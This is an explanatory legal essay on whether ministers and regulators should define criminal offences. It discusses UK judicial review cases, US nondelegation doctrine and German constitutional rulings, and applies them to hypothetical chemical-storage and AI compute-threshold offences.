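These practical arguments are much stronger for the details of an offence than for the offence itself. The Health and Safety Executive needs to add a new virus to a list within days, but it doesn't need to make breaking laboratory safety rules a crime, because Parliament did that in 1974. Kingsley Napley, which agreed with the proposal in principle, raised the harder case of a scientific or technical development that makes a new offence urgent. If the regulator could not act, the public would depend on how quickly the government did. A power to create temporary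 offences might deal with this. Each offence would lapse unless Parliament put it into an Act within, say, a year.

The American scholar Dan Kahan made a more fundamental argument in *Is Chevron Relevant to Federal Criminal Law?* (1996). Congress, he observed, writes many federal crimes in such open terms that judges have to finish them, case by case. The real choice is therefore often between judges and the executive, with the legislature having already left the job half done. Kahan preferred the executive. He proposed that courts should defer to the Justice Department's reasonable readings of unclear criminal statutes, because the department knew more than judges about how the law worked, answered to an elected president, and could restrain overambitious local prosecutors. (The Supreme Court abandoned the general doctrine behind this proposal in 2024, but Kahan's comparison between judges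 and officials does not depend on it.)

The comparison matters for any offence in a technical field. Suppose Parliament wrote the whole brenzol offence itself and, lacking the expertise to choose a figure, banned storing "an unsafe quantity". A firm with 300 kilograms would not know whether it had committed a crime until a court decided. A limit of 500 kilograms set by a minister would be less democratic, but the firm could look it up beforehand.

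The main objection to Kahan is that officials who enforce an offence have reasons to define it broadly. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, made a milder version of this point to the Law Commission. It said that people who work in one regulatory field tend to think any breach of that field's rules is very serious and deserves prosecution. It thought this was understandable, and a good reason to have someone outside the field decide what is criminal.

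Jeremy Horder defended the wider practice in *Bureaucratic criminal law* (2014), an essay on offences that officials create to support regulation. He knew the opposing case well, because he was one of the five commissioners when the Law Commission published its proposal. Chalmers and Leverick draw on the essay to make the point that the number of offences has to be understood in the context of everything modern governments regulate. A state that inspects food, ships and care homes will need many rules and will want some way to punish people who ignore them. This explains the need for penalties better than it explains why so many of them need to be criminal, now that regulators have more civil penalties available.

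### Consultation in place of a vote

Another argument for delegation is that it may give the people affected more influence. The owner of a small chemicals firm can't table an amendment to a bill. But if the department consults on draft regulations, she can explain that a standard brenzol tanker holds 520 kilograms, so a limit of 500 would make every full delivery illegal. An official who understands the problem can correct the draft that afternoon.

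Chalmers and Leverick want a parliamentary vote on every serious offence. For other offences, they argue that direct participation through consultation could make the law legitimate in another way. A University of Glasgow summary of their project makes clear that they want consultation in all cases, so a serious offence would need both a vote and consultation. Local Government Regulation, which spoke for councils, had made a similar proposal to the Law Commission in 2010. It suggested that any offence punishable with prison should need a vote of approval, or that specialist committees of MPs should examine secondary legislation more closely.

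It is hard to define a "serious" business offence because the obvious test is imprisonment, and a company cannot be imprisoned. If a vote were required only for imprisonable offences, ministers could avoid one by choosing an unlimited fine instead, which may be the heaviest penalty a court can impose on a company. The Law Commission's test of seriousness covered both imprisonment and unlimited fines.

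Chalmers and Leverick want consultation to meet certain minimum requirements. One plausible benchmark is the government code that the Law Commission printed at the front of its 2010 paper. Under the code, departments were to consult while they could still change the policy, normally for at least 12 weeks, and to aim the consultation at the people it was meant to reach. They were also to analyse the replies carefully and give clear feedback. Practice has often fallen short. Chalmers and Leverick found that the official documents accompanying an instrument commonly stated only that there was "broad support" for the measure. A reader cannot tell from that who objected or whether the department changed anything as a result.

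The Chamber of Shipping, the trade body for British shipowners, has plenty of experience of consultations. It told the Law Commission that consultees are at a disadvantage and can rarely bring about substantive change. This is some evidence that industry does not usually get its way, although a trade body has an obvious interest in saying so.

Most replies to a consultation can come from organised interests, as they did in the Law Commission's own. It ran for three months and drew about three dozen responses on the proposal that only Acts of Parliament should create crimes. Trade associations, lawyers, judges, regulators and councils responded. No consumer group, trade union or victims' group appears among them, though trading standards officers represented consumers' interests and the RSPCA those of animals.

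The replies also followed the respondents' interests fairly closely. Business groups mostly wanted Parliament to decide, and regulators mostly did not. EEF, the manufacturers' association, spoke of a "serious democratic deficit", but also said the ease of making regulations had led to too many of them. Lawyers were divided, while judges and magistrates mostly supported the proposal. The exercise was very useful for finding problems, including the barristers' question about the 1974 Act, but it would have been a poor way to find out what the public wanted.

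Consulting regulated firms can answer democratic complaints from the likely defendants, but not from the people the rule is supposed to protect. Hearing from the firms reduces the risk that a minister will punish people under a rule that is unfair or impossible to follow. But residents near a brenzol depot would bear most of the harm from an explosion, and few of them will read a consultation on storage limits. The firms have no reason to argue for a stricter limit on the residents' behalf.

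The same problem would be acute with frontier AI. A few large developers would have the staff to write long replies, and much of the evidence about what a safety test can detect would come from their own work. A department would need their information, but it would be unwise to treat their agreement as public consent. The department could reduce its dependence on them by paying independent experts to respond, publishing every reply, and explaining which changes it made at a developer's request.

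### Three decisions in one offence

Creating a crime means deciding that a kind of conduct deserves punishment, filling in the details, and setting the maximum penalty. People who argue about who should create crimes are often arguing about different parts of this. Three British Acts show that different people can make each decision. Two came up earlier in the argument, and the third is the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which a group of City lawyers offered to the Law Commission as an example of acceptable delegation.

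| | Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 | Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 | Animal Welfare Act 2006, section 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that conduct is criminal | Parliament (carrying on a regulated financial activity without permission) | Parliament (breaking any health and safety regulation) | Ministers |
| Who fills in the details | Ministers, by listing the activities | Ministers, mostly on the regulator's recommendation | Ministers |
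| Who sets the maximum penalty | Parliament | Parliament | Ministers, for convictions in magistrates' courts |

The case for requiring an Act is strongest for the maximum penalty. Setting one takes no technical knowledge, the figure seldom needs to change quickly, and Parliament can write it in a single line. It is hard to see why ministers, rather than the Scottish Parliament, should have chosen the prison terms in the Scottish water regulations.

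The City lawyers wanted ministers to be able to amend the list of financial activities quickly, which seems reasonable for a detail of this kind because new types of investment appear all the time. The danger is that a wide enough power over details, such as a power to list "any substance" as a dangerous chemical, becomes a power over the whole offence.

The 1974 Act is the difficult case because MPs made it a crime to break rules that nobody had yet written. On one reading, they condemned disobedience and left ministers to decide what conduct to prohibit, which is roughly what the critics object to. But the Act limits what the regulations may be about, so MPs can also be said to have condemned putting people at risk through work. This second reading seems to fit a rule on guarding a saw better than one on keeping a form for five years, though breaking either can be an offence under the same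 section.

A practical test is whether an MP who voted for the Act could tell a constituent, in a sentence or two, what sort of behaviour can now lead to a conviction. An MP could do this for the financial services offence without having read the list of activities, but a peer asked to vote for clause 34 of the Children and Social Work Bill could not have said what sort of behaviour might lead to a conviction under it.

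## When can a UK court strike down an offence made by a minister?

A UK court can quash (cancel) a statutory instrument, though not an Act of Parliament, because a minister has only the powers that Parliament has granted. *National Council for Civil Liberties v Secretary of State* (Green and Kerr, 2024), a High Court judgment on protest law, quotes the Supreme Court's explanation that a court which quashes an unauthorised instrument "is upholding the supremacy of Parliament over the Executive".

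Whether a firm can challenge the brenzol limit in court therefore depends on who set it. If Parliament wrote 500 kilograms into the Act, a firm that thinks the figure absurd can only lobby for a new Act. If a minister chose the figure, the firm can ask the High Court for judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it chose wisely. The firm must normally apply promptly and within three months. England and Fox (2026) point out in a Hansard Society briefing, *Last-minute powers and limited scrutiny*, that when an Act leaves the core of a policy to regulations, the entire framework becomes vulnerable to legal challenge, and even the threat of a case can delay it.

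A court can strike down regulations even if both Houses of Parliament have approved them. The government asked Green and Kerr to look less closely at regulations approved this way, but they refused because Parliament examines statutory instruments less thoroughly than bills.

### Grounds for quashing

The most basic ground is that the minister went beyond the enabling power, which lawyers call acting *ultra vires*. If the Act lets a minister list substances that catch fire below 60°C, the minister cannot list brenzol, which catches fire at 70°C. Judges are stricter with Henry VIII powers. If the scope of such a power is in real doubt, they choose the narrower reading, because they assume Parliament rarely means to let a minister rewrite an Act.

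A minister's failure to consult can also be a ground for challenge. The classic case is *Aylesbury Mushrooms* (1972). An Act required the minister to consult employers' organisations before setting up an industrial training board, which could charge firms a levy. The ministry posted a letter to the Mushroom Growers' Association, but it never arrived. The judge held that sending a letter was not consultation, so the order did not bind the association's members, but it still bound everyone else.

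Where the Act doesn't mention consultation, the duty to consult is much weaker. In the protest case, the Court of Appeal confirmed that ministers have no general duty to consult the people a new law will affect (Underhill, 2025, *The National Council for Civil Liberties, R (on the application of)*). A duty can arise from a promise, an established practice or, exceptionally, where failing to consult would be conspicuously unfair. A minister who does start a formal consultation must do it properly, which includes asking early enough for the answers to influence the decision.

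Irrationality is harder to prove. The challenger must show that no reasonable minister could have made the decision on the evidence. A challenge succeeded in *Javed* (2001), against an order that listed Pakistan as a country with, in general, no serious risk of persecution. The Court of Appeal held that the minister could not reasonably have reached that conclusion, given the evidence about the treatment of women and of Ahmadis, a religious minority. It did so even though both Houses of Parliament had approved the order.

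The last main ground is a breach of the European Convention on Human Rights, which the Human Rights Act 1998 brought into UK law. If an Act breaches the Convention, the higher courts can only say so in a formal declaration and leave Parliament to deal with it. They can quash an instrument for the same breach, unless an Act required the minister to make it that way. In a 2019 housing benefit case, the Supreme Court held that even a tribunal with no power to quash regulations must disregard a provision that breaches someone's Convention rights.

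### Raising the point at trial

Most people first think about whether a regulation is valid when they face prosecution for breaking it, long after the three months have passed. In *Boddington v British Transport Police* (1999), a man smoked on a train after the operator banned smoking in every carriage. The magistrates fined him £10 under a railway byelaw, a kind of delegated legislation. He argued that the byelaw allowed the operator to restrict smoking but not to ban it altogether.

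The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that he could make that argument as a defence in the magistrates' court. A byelaw applies to everyone, and he had no sensible opportunity to challenge it before his arrest. It would be unjust to convict him under an unlawful rule merely because he had not gone to the High Court first. He still lost, because the court thought the total ban was lawful.

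*R v Wicks* (1998) set a limit on this defence. A council had served a planning enforcement notice on Wicks, ordering him to take down part of a building, and prosecuted him when he didn't. He wanted to argue at trial that the council had acted in bad faith. The House of Lords did not let him, because planning law gave him a right of appeal against the notice and he could also have sought judicial review. It read the planning Act as requiring the prosecutor to prove only that the notice was valid on its face and that no court had quashed it.

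A chemicals firm would therefore probably be better placed under a general regulation than under an order addressed to it by name. If it thinks the 500-kilogram limit is invalid, it can store 600 kilograms and, if prosecuted, argue in its defence that the limit is invalid. If the regulator serves a stop notice and the Act provides an appeal, the firm should appeal rather than ignore the notice. Breaching even a general regulation is a poor gamble, because a sincere but mistaken belief that the rule was invalid is no defence. An acquittal by magistrates also leaves the regulation in force, and other magistrates may find it valid.

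### The fight over "more than minor"

The protest case shows how the first ground works when a minister defines a term that an offence depends on. Under the Public Order Act 1986, police in England and Wales can impose conditions on a march or assembly that they reasonably believe may cause "serious disruption to the life of the community". Anyone who knowingly or recklessly breaks a condition commits an offence. The Act did not define serious disruption, and in 2022 Parliament gave the Home Secretary a Henry VIII power to make regulations about its meaning. Before the bill containing that power passed, a minister, Victoria Atkins, assured MPs that "the threshold will be clarified, not changed".

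After disruptive protests by the climate group Just Stop Oil, the government wanted "serious" disruption to include any disruption that was "more than minor". It first tried to add this definition to another bill, but the House of Lords rejected the change on 7 February 2023. On 27 April, before that bill had become law, the Home Secretary, Suella Braverman, laid draft regulations to much the same effect. A Lords committee said it knew of no earlier case in which ministers had used delegated legislation to bring back what the House had just rejected. The Commons approved the draft on 12 June. The Lords approved it the next day, but expressed regret and asked the government to withdraw it. The regulations took effect on 15 June.

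The Home Office said the regulations created no new offence, which was technically true. But according to Green and Kerr, it assumed in its economic note that police would impose 20% to 50% more conditions, and estimated that prosecutions would rise from 907 a year to between 1,088 and 1,361. The judges saw no sensible difference between widening an offence and widening the circumstances in which people can commit it.

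Liberty, a civil liberties group, began its challenge on 23 June 2023. In May 2024 the High Court ruled that the regulations went beyond the power and that the consultation had been unfair, because the Home Office had asked only law enforcement bodies for their views. It rejected Liberty's broader argument about bypassing Parliament. The High Court's *Liberty v Home Office Press summary* (2024) explains that no constitutional principle stops Parliament from approving in an instrument what it earlier refused to put in an Act. The Lords' defeat of the amendment, which had made the affair notorious, was therefore not a reason to quash the regulations.

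The government appealed, arguing that a power to define a term covers any definition the words can bear, and that Parliament had itself used "more than minor" to define serious disruption for other protest offences in 2023. Underhill, with whom the other two judges agreed, rejected both arguments in May 2025. "Serious" implies a high threshold and "minor" a low one, so "serious" could not cover everything that was more than minor. Parliament can give a word an unusual definition in its own Acts without authorising a minister to do the same.

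He added that he would have reached the same result even if the Act's wording could have carried the definition. The 1986 Act balanced a fundamental right against the interests of other people, breach of a condition was a crime, and the power was a Henry VIII power, so Parliament was unlikely to have meant a minister to change that balance. A minister with a power to define "unsafe" in a future offence would face the same kind of argument if the definition covered activities that carried only a slight risk.

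The government did win on consultation. The Court of Appeal treated the Home Office's talks with the police as "essentially intra-governmental" and a sensible way to learn whether the rules would work, so the Home Office did not have to hear from protesters too. That reasoning relied on the police being part of the state. It would fit a department that takes advice from its own regulator, but less clearly one that privately agrees a definition with an industry's largest companies.

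Ekins (2024), in *The Government's court defeat on public order regulations*, argued for tougher protest laws but thought ministers had been wrong to make these regulations and did not blame the court for its ruling. Ministers who wanted a lower threshold could still have asked Parliament to pass an Act.

### What happened to the people convicted

The regulations stayed in use for almost two years because the High Court suspended its quashing order while the government appealed. In February 2025, nine months after the High Court ruled the regulations unlawful, a magistrates' court convicted three men over a slow march held in London on the day the regulations took effect. According to Just Stop Oil (2025), which organised the march, each man received a 12-month conditional discharge and had to pay £333 in costs.

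This was possible because a 2022 amendment to the Senior Courts Act 1981 requires courts to treat an instrument as valid while its quashing is suspended. Once the quashing takes effect, it normally applies retrospectively, including to the period of suspension. The government decided not to appeal again, and Liberty (2025) announced in June that the regulations were void. In law, the court had therefore convicted the three men under a definition that was never valid.

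Quashing a regulation does not quash convictions under it. Each convicted person has to go back to court and ask for an extension, because the time limit for an appeal has usually passed. People who pleaded guilty in a magistrates' court have generally lost the ordinary right to appeal against conviction and need a less direct route. Raj Chada, a defence solicitor, told the Law Gazette that his firm was urgently reviewing its clients' cases and considering appeals. Liberty wanted the government to review every arrest and conviction itself, which would have spared people the expense of going back to court.

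Some of the convictions may still be sound, because some marches probably caused serious disruption in the ordinary sense and police could have imposed the same conditions under the old law. The Home Office told Hyphen that the ruling did not affect the central powers police use to manage protests (*Government loses appeal over controversial anti-protest law*, 2025). Defendants could also be acquitted without the ruling. A judge acquitted the climate activist Greta Thunberg in February 2024, three months before the High Court's decision, on the ground that the police condition was too unclear to be lawful.

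### Wikipedia and the size thresholds

A court is usually less likely to strike down a minister's regulations if they set a number than if they redefine a word. For example, the Online Safety Act 2023, which regulates online platforms, puts its heaviest duties on "Category 1" services and leaves ministers to decide which services qualify. As SCL's *High Court dismisses Wikimedia's claim judicial review case* (2025) explains, the minister must set thresholds using the number of UK users, the service's functions and any other relevant characteristics.

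The minister made regulations in 2025 after taking advice from Ofcom, the communications regulator. Under these, a service falls into Category 1 if it has more than 34 million monthly UK users and a system that recommends content to them. The threshold is 7 million if users can also forward or share content. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, feared that Wikipedia would fall into Category 1. According to the legal blog obiterj (2025), the foundation was concerned that the resulting duties would be unmanageable and incompatible with the way Wikipedia operates.

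Johnson (2025), in *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science Innovation and Technology*, rejected all four grounds of the challenge that August. Wikimedia had argued, among other things, that the minister had not properly considered, as the Act required, how the number of users affects the spread of content. But the judge also warned, according to MLex's *Wikipedia loses UK categorization challenge to Online Safety Act* (2025), that the ruling was not a "green light" for the regulator and the minister to run the scheme in a way that seriously impeded Wikipedia. Ofcom had not yet put Wikipedia in Category 1, so a later decision to do so could bring a fresh challenge.

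Liberty's case was different mostly because of what Parliament had delegated. A judge can compare a minister's definition of "serious" with the word's ordinary meaning, but has no similar test for whether a threshold should be 7 million users or 9 million. If an Act requires a minister to weigh certain factors and choose a figure, a challenger has to show that the minister ignored one of the factors, or that nobody sensible could have chosen that figure. Showing that the threshold catches a harmless service isn't enough, since almost any numerical threshold will catch a few.

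This probably makes a compute threshold fairly hard to challenge in court, provided the department can explain how it chose the threshold. The comparison is imperfect because the main penalties for breaching Category 1 duties are civil fines. Judges may read the enabling power more narrowly where a threshold decides who can go to prison, as Underhill did partly because of the criminal consequences.

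### Fair notice when an offence refers to another text

Even a minister who stays within the power must give people fair notice. Article 7 of the Convention forbids a state to convict anyone for something that was not an offence when they did it, or to impose a heavier penalty than the law then allowed. The European Court of Human Rights also reads it as requiring that people can find the law and foresee, with legal advice if necessary, what would make them guilty.

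In 2020 the European Court of Human Rights applied this to offences that depend on another document. Armenian prosecutors had charged a former president, Robert Kocharyan, with overthrowing the constitutional order, an offence the criminal code defined by reference to the constitution. Armenia's Constitutional Court asked the European court whether such a "blanket reference" was allowed.

The Strasbourg court advised that defining an offence by reference to another text does not in itself breach Article 7. The two texts, read together, must let people foresee what is criminal. The clearest method is for the criminal provision to refer to the other text explicitly and set out the elements of the offence. The other text must not extend the offence beyond the scope set by the criminal provision. The opinion is not binding, and the UK has not joined the protocol under which Armenia requested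 it, but the Human Rights Act requires UK courts to take such opinions into account.

Suppose regulations make it an offence to store brenzol above the temperature in an industry standard "as amended from time to time". If the next edition cuts the maximum from 25°C to 20°C, the offence still concerns storage temperature, and a firm that follows the standard can see what has changed. If the new edition also requires annual staff training, a court should not treat missed training as a crime, because the offence says nothing about training. A standard is probably accessible enough to businesses even if they have to buy it. A pass mark that the regulator keeps secret would be much harder to defend, which could matter for any AI offence that depends on confidential safety tests.

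Companies get less benefit from Article 7 than private individuals do. In *Cantoni v France* (1996), a supermarket manager complained that French law did not make clear which products only pharmacists could sell. The Strasbourg court ruled against him, partly because people in business can be expected to take special care and get advice. British law adds a modest protection under the Statutory Instruments Act 1946. A defendant can escape conviction by proving that the official publisher had not yet issued the instrument, unless the prosecutor shows that the government had taken reasonable steps to publicise it. This defence does not cover an outside standard to which the instrument refers.

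### Planning a long project under a doubtful threshold

Liberty filed its claim nine days after the Home Secretary's regulations were made, but it took two years to have them struck down. An AI developer could plan, train and release a model in less time, so it might have to make all its main decisions before knowing whether the threshold was lawful.

The danger is easiest to miss when the regulations relax an offence. Suppose a licensing offence applies to training runs above 10^25 operations, and a minister raises the threshold to 10^26. A developer starts an unlicensed run at 5 × 10^25. A campaign group then persuades a court that the minister had no power to raise the threshold, and the old one returns, as the 1986 wording did after Liberty's case. The developer would have a strong argument under Article 7 against conviction for training that the published law allowed at the time. But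 it could hardly use that argument for training after the ruling, so if the run was unfinished, it would have to stop or get a licence.

The court can delay the quashing or limit its retrospective effect, and the 2022 amendment requires judges to consider people who relied on the instrument. But a developer can't count on the court doing either when it signs a contract for computing power.

If the minister instead lowers the threshold and the developer thinks the change is unlawful, it can comply while it challenges the regulations, or carry on and, if prosecuted, argue in its defence that they are invalid, as *Boddington* allows. Complying may delay the developer by months, and English law gives no general right to compensation for obeying an invalid regulation. If it carries on and the court upholds the threshold, the company could be convicted, and perhaps its managers too.

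Winning in the High Court may not settle the matter either. In 2025 the Home Secretary used an order to ban the protest group Palestine Action as a terrorist organisation, which made supporting it a crime. The High Court ruled the ban disproportionate in February 2026 but left it in force pending an appeal. London's police said they would stop arresting supporters but keep gathering evidence (Fox, 2026, *UK High Court rules Palestine Action terror ban is unlawful*, CNN). They later resumed arrests. By the time the Court of Appeal upheld the ban, prosecutors had charged more than 700 people (*Over 700 cases against Palestine Action supporters set to go ahead*, The Jewish Chronicle). The group's co-founder said she would take the case to the Supreme Court.

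A developer that relied on a High Court victory to restart a forbidden training run could be in the same position as those defendants. Its lawyers would probably tell it to keep to the stricter threshold until the appeals were over, and by then the planned model might no longer be worth training.

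## How do other legal systems limit crimes defined by regulators?

A British court can quash a minister's regulations, but it cannot rule that Parliament gave the minister too much power. In the United States and Germany, a written constitution binds the legislature, so a defendant can argue that the enabling statute is invalid. American judges almost never accept this argument. German judges accepted it in 2016, in a case about beef labels, but have since been more lenient towards such statutes.

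### The intelligible principle

The US Constitution gives all legislative powers to Congress, and courts infer that Congress may not delegate them, a rule known as the nondelegation doctrine. In practice, Congress can leave a great deal to executive agencies as long as the statute gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow.

The test is easy to pass. *USA v. Pheasant* (Miller, 2025), an appeal ruling on off-road driving, lists instructions from Congress that the Supreme Court has accepted, such as to set prices that are "fair and equitable" and air-quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". The Court has struck down statutes for failing it only twice, both times in 1935, because Congress had set no policy or standard.

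One of the two 1935 cases, *Schechter Poultry*, was a criminal prosecution. A New Deal statute let the president approve "codes of fair competition" drafted by trade groups, and made it a crime to break them. The Supreme Court overturned the convictions of the Schechters, who ran poultry slaughterhouses in Brooklyn. The case is old, but it is an obvious one to cite for anyone charged under an AI standard that developers had written for themselves. The prosecution would need to show that the statute behind the standard, unlike the New Deal statute, gave it a purpose and limits.

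### Four cases and an unanswered question

In *Grimaud* (1911), prosecutors charged shepherds with grazing sheep in a California forest reserve without a permit. Congress had told the Secretary of Agriculture to regulate the use of the reserves and protect them from destruction, and had itself set the punishment for breaking the rules. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the arrangement, reasoning that an administrative rule does not become legislation merely because breaking it is an offence. But the land belonged to the government, and Congress has especially wide powers over federal property, so the case is weaker authority for rules about what a private company does on its own premises.

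*Touby* (1991) concerned designer drugs. It is a federal crime to make or sell a listed drug, but listing one took so long that chemists could slightly alter a listed drug and sell the new version legally until it was listed too. Congress therefore let the Attorney General list a drug temporarily where this was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". The defendants, convicted over a drug called Euphoria, argued that Congress could not let the Attorney General define a crime in this way.

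The Court upheld the power without deciding whether Congress must give an agency more specific guidance when its rules carry criminal penalties, because it found that this statute would pass a stricter test anyway. The Attorney General had to consider the pattern of abuse and the risk to public health, and had to publish a notice 30 days in advance. A temporary listing expired after a year, or 18 months at most. The Court has never said how many of these limits a criminal statute needs.

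It came close in *Gundy* (2019). A 2006 statute required sex offenders to register or face up to ten years in prison, and it let the Attorney General "specify the applicability" of the requirement to people convicted before the statute passed. Four justices upheld this power by reading it narrowly. They said the Attorney General had to register these people as soon as was feasible, so his discretion was mostly about timing. Neil Gorsuch wrote for the three dissenters that Congress had let the nation's chief prosecutor write a criminal code for half a million people. Samuel Alito voted to uphold the power but said he would reconsider the test if a majority wanted to. No opinion had majority support, and the Court left the question from *Touby* open.

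Many lawyers then expected the Court to tighten the test. In its next big case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld, by six votes to three, the charges that American telephone companies pay to subsidise services for rural and poor customers. The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case begins by describing "another bad year for nondelegation". The Court held that Congress must set the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power clearly enough for courts and the public to check whether the agency has obeyed.

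The majority also refused to apply a stricter test to statutes that raise revenue. That makes a special test for crimes look somewhat less likely, though the case concerned revenue and the Court did not discuss prison. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, suggested that the majority has less interest in reviving the nondelegation doctrine because it has found other ways to restrain agencies. In June 2026 the Court gave no reasons when it turned down another nondelegation case, a challenge to limits on refrigerant chemicals (Clark, 2026, *Supreme Court rebuffs bid to curb EPA climate authority*).

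### A taillight and a prescription

The question has arisen again in the case of Gregory Pheasant, who rangers say rode a dirt bike at night without a taillight on federal land in Nevada in 2021. The regulation requiring a taillight was issued under a statute that directs the Secretary of the Interior to make rules for the "management, use, and protection of the public lands". Anyone who "knowingly and willfully" breaks one of these rules faces up to a year in prison. A trial judge dismissed the charge because he thought the statute gave the Secretary almost unlimited power.

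The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reinstated it in February 2025. Miller, who wrote the opinion, pointed to other parts of the statute that require the Secretary to balance uses such as recreation and mining, and to keep the land productive. He also held that the ordinary test applies to rules with criminal penalties. The doctrine concerns whether Congress has given away legislative power, and the prospect of prison for breaking the rules does not make a power more legislative. In his view, Congress had created the offence and the agency had filled in the details. By the same reasoning, the offence of breaking a British health and safety regulation dates from 1974, even if the regulation itself is newer. That would settle the question that barristers put to the Law Commission.

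In October 2025 the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear *USA v. Pheasant* (2025), with two judges dissenting. Patrick Bumatay thought Congress must define both the prohibited act and the penalty. If he is right, much of American regulatory criminal law is invalid, including every offence that consists simply of breaking an agency's rules. Lawrence VanDyke proposed a less drastic test, requiring the statute to place a "meaningful constraint" on the agency.

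The Cato Institute's *Congress Can't Delegate Away Its Power to Define Crimes*, which summarizes the libertarian think tank's brief supporting Pheasant, also argues that courts are inconsistent. They are strict with vague criminal statutes, which give police and prosecutors too much discretion, but lenient with statutes that give rule-makers the same discretion. Cato thinks courts should apply one rigorous standard to both. The comparison has some force, but Pheasant, unlike someone charged under a vague statute, could have looked up the rule beforehand.

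A second case is closer to the problem of defining unsafe AI. A jury convicted Thomas Keller, a pain specialist in California, on four counts of illegally distributing drugs. Registered doctors may prescribe opioids, but a regulation requires each prescription to have "a legitimate medical purpose" and fall within the usual course of professional practice. His lawyers argue in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Linker and Borden, 2026) that this regulation alone separates a lawful prescriber from a felon. The government replies that Congress later put the same wording into the Act (Duva and Roberts, 2026).

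Anyone can see whether a bike has a taillight, but deciding whether a prescription was legitimate requires a judgement about good medical practice. Deciding whether an AI model was safe to release would require a similar judgement about good engineering. In *Ruan* (2022), the US Supreme Court gave doctors some protection by requiring prosecutors to prove that the doctor knew the prescription was unauthorised or intended it to be. A fault element like this makes a delegated definition much less harsh, because someone who makes an honest mistake about what it prohibits can be acquitted.

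American appeals courts have mostly avoided the question from *Touby*. According to Linker and Borden, two of them apply the ordinary test until the Supreme Court says otherwise, and several others have found that the statute at issue would pass a stricter test anyway. The Ninth Circuit, however, rejected a stricter test outright. *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Sauer, Duva and Lee, 2026) urged the justices not to take Pheasant's case, partly because he had not yet stood trial. The justices were due to consider his petition on 28 September 2026 (*Gregory W. Pheasant, Petitioner v. United States*, 2026). Refusing to hear the case would not mean that they agreed with Miller. His ruling would remain binding in nine western states, including California, and the question would stay open elsewhere.

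### Who decides what the statute means

For forty years, American judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright* (2024). Judges must now interpret ambiguous statutes themselves, as Mondaq's *Tax Law Increasingly Subject To Administrative And Constitutional Law* explains.

*Loper Bright* changed less in criminal law than elsewhere, because the Court had already said in 2014 that interpreting criminal statutes was a job for judges. Two weeks before *Loper Bright*, the Court held in *Garland v. Cargill* that the firearms agency had misread the federal ban on machine guns by applying it to bump stocks, attachments that let a semi-automatic rifle fire very quickly. The agency had said for years that most bump stocks were legal. In 2018 it announced that the ban covered them, and owners had to destroy them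 or risk up to ten years in prison.

*Loper Bright* left in place the powers that Congress expressly gives agencies. If an American statute bans storing "a dangerous quantity" of brenzol and the agency announces that this means 500 kilograms, a judge may find the figure persuasive but does not have to follow it. If the statute instead bans storing more than "the quantity set by regulation", the agency's figure is the law, provided the agency stayed within its power and reasoned sensibly. So if Congress wanted a regulator to define unsafe training, it would have to say so in the statute. It might have to say so very clearly, because under the "major questions" doctrine the Court doubts that Congress leaves matters of great economic and political significance to an agency by implication.

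The Court is still working out how far its rejection of deference applies in criminal justice. In October 2026 it considered whether trial judges should defer to the US Sentencing Commission's reading of the federal sentencing guidelines. According to *Could A Criminal Sentencing Case Upend Loper Bright?* (Buehler, 2026), Gorsuch feared that deferring would put a "pretty big hole" in that rejection, but the other justices seemed less worried.

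### The 2025 executive order

American officials do not know how many regulatory crimes they enforce either. President Trump's executive order of 9 May 2025, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, gave each agency a year to list the regulatory offences that it or the Justice Department can enforce, with the penalties and the fault element for each. Agencies also had to publish their lists and update them every year. The order strongly discourages prosecution for any offence missing from the lists.

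Under the order, agencies should also state when a new rule creates criminal liability, identify the authorising statute, and specify the fault element. Proposed strict liability offences get extra review in the White House. The order does not cover immigration enforcement or national security, and the national security exception could matter if a government treated frontier AI as a security issue.

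Agencies also had 45 days to publish guidance on when they would refer a breach to prosecutors. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Labor were among those that published guidance in 2025, largely adopting the factors in the order. These include the harm the breach caused or risked, the defendant's likely gain, and whether the defendant had specialist knowledge or a licence in the field. The last factor would count against an AI company, since it would have specialist knowledge of its own industry.

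The order repealed no offences. It gives defendants no right to have a charge dismissed, and the next president can cancel it. Still, a public list giving each offence's fault element would help companies comply. Such a list also goes further than the Commons Justice Committee's proposal to have explanatory memoranda identify new offences.

### Germany and the beef labels

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, allows punishment only if the law defined the offence before it was committed. An offence that can lead to prison must be based on an Act of parliament. Under a separate article, any Act that lets a minister make regulations must specify the "content, purpose and scope" of that power. The Federal Constitutional Court concludes from these provisions that parliament must decide what kind of conduct is criminal and how severely courts may punish it, and that a ministry may only make the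 offence more specific.

The Beef Labelling Act went beyond this. It set a penalty of up to a year in prison for breaking EU rules on labelling beef, but only those rules that a ministry picked out in a regulation. The Act's main guidance to the ministry was that the penalties should be necessary to enforce the EU rules. On 21 September 2016 the court struck the offence down because parliament had left the ministry to decide which breaches were crimes, a choice that belonged to parliament. A butcher who read the Act could tell that breaking some EU labelling rule might be a crime, but not which one. Several British powers, such as section 12 of the Animal Welfare Act 2006, would probably fail this test.

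The court was more permissive on 11 March 2020, when it upheld an offence in the food and animal feed code much like the one in the Beef Labelling Act. Here too a ministry's regulation identified the EU rules whose breach was criminal. But the ministry could choose only EU rules that matched, in content, the kinds of rule the code allowed it to make itself, which the code described in some detail. A reader could therefore work out from the code what sort of conduct could be criminal, though only by following a long chain of cross-references. The court accepted this complexity partly because the offence was aimed at food businesses, which can be expected to know the rules of their trade.

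The court also excused a one-day gap between German and EU law. In 2016 Germany changed its insider-dealing and market-manipulation offences to refer to a new EU regulation. The change took effect on 2 July, but the main EU rules did not apply until 3 July. Defendants argued that market abuse had been legal for that day, and that they were entitled to the most lenient law in force since their acts. In 2018 a panel of the court rejected the argument, because a German statute may refer to an EU text that does not yet apply.

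After these rulings, the 2016 decision looks more like a requirement to draft carefully than a ban on delegation. Parliament can still use a list if the Act makes clear what belongs on it. Germany's narcotics law, for example, lets the government add substances to the lists that its drug offences depend on. In urgent cases the health ministry can add one without the usual approval of the upper house, but the addition lapses after a year. The US Congress had set much the same time limit on the Attorney General's power at issue in *Touby*.

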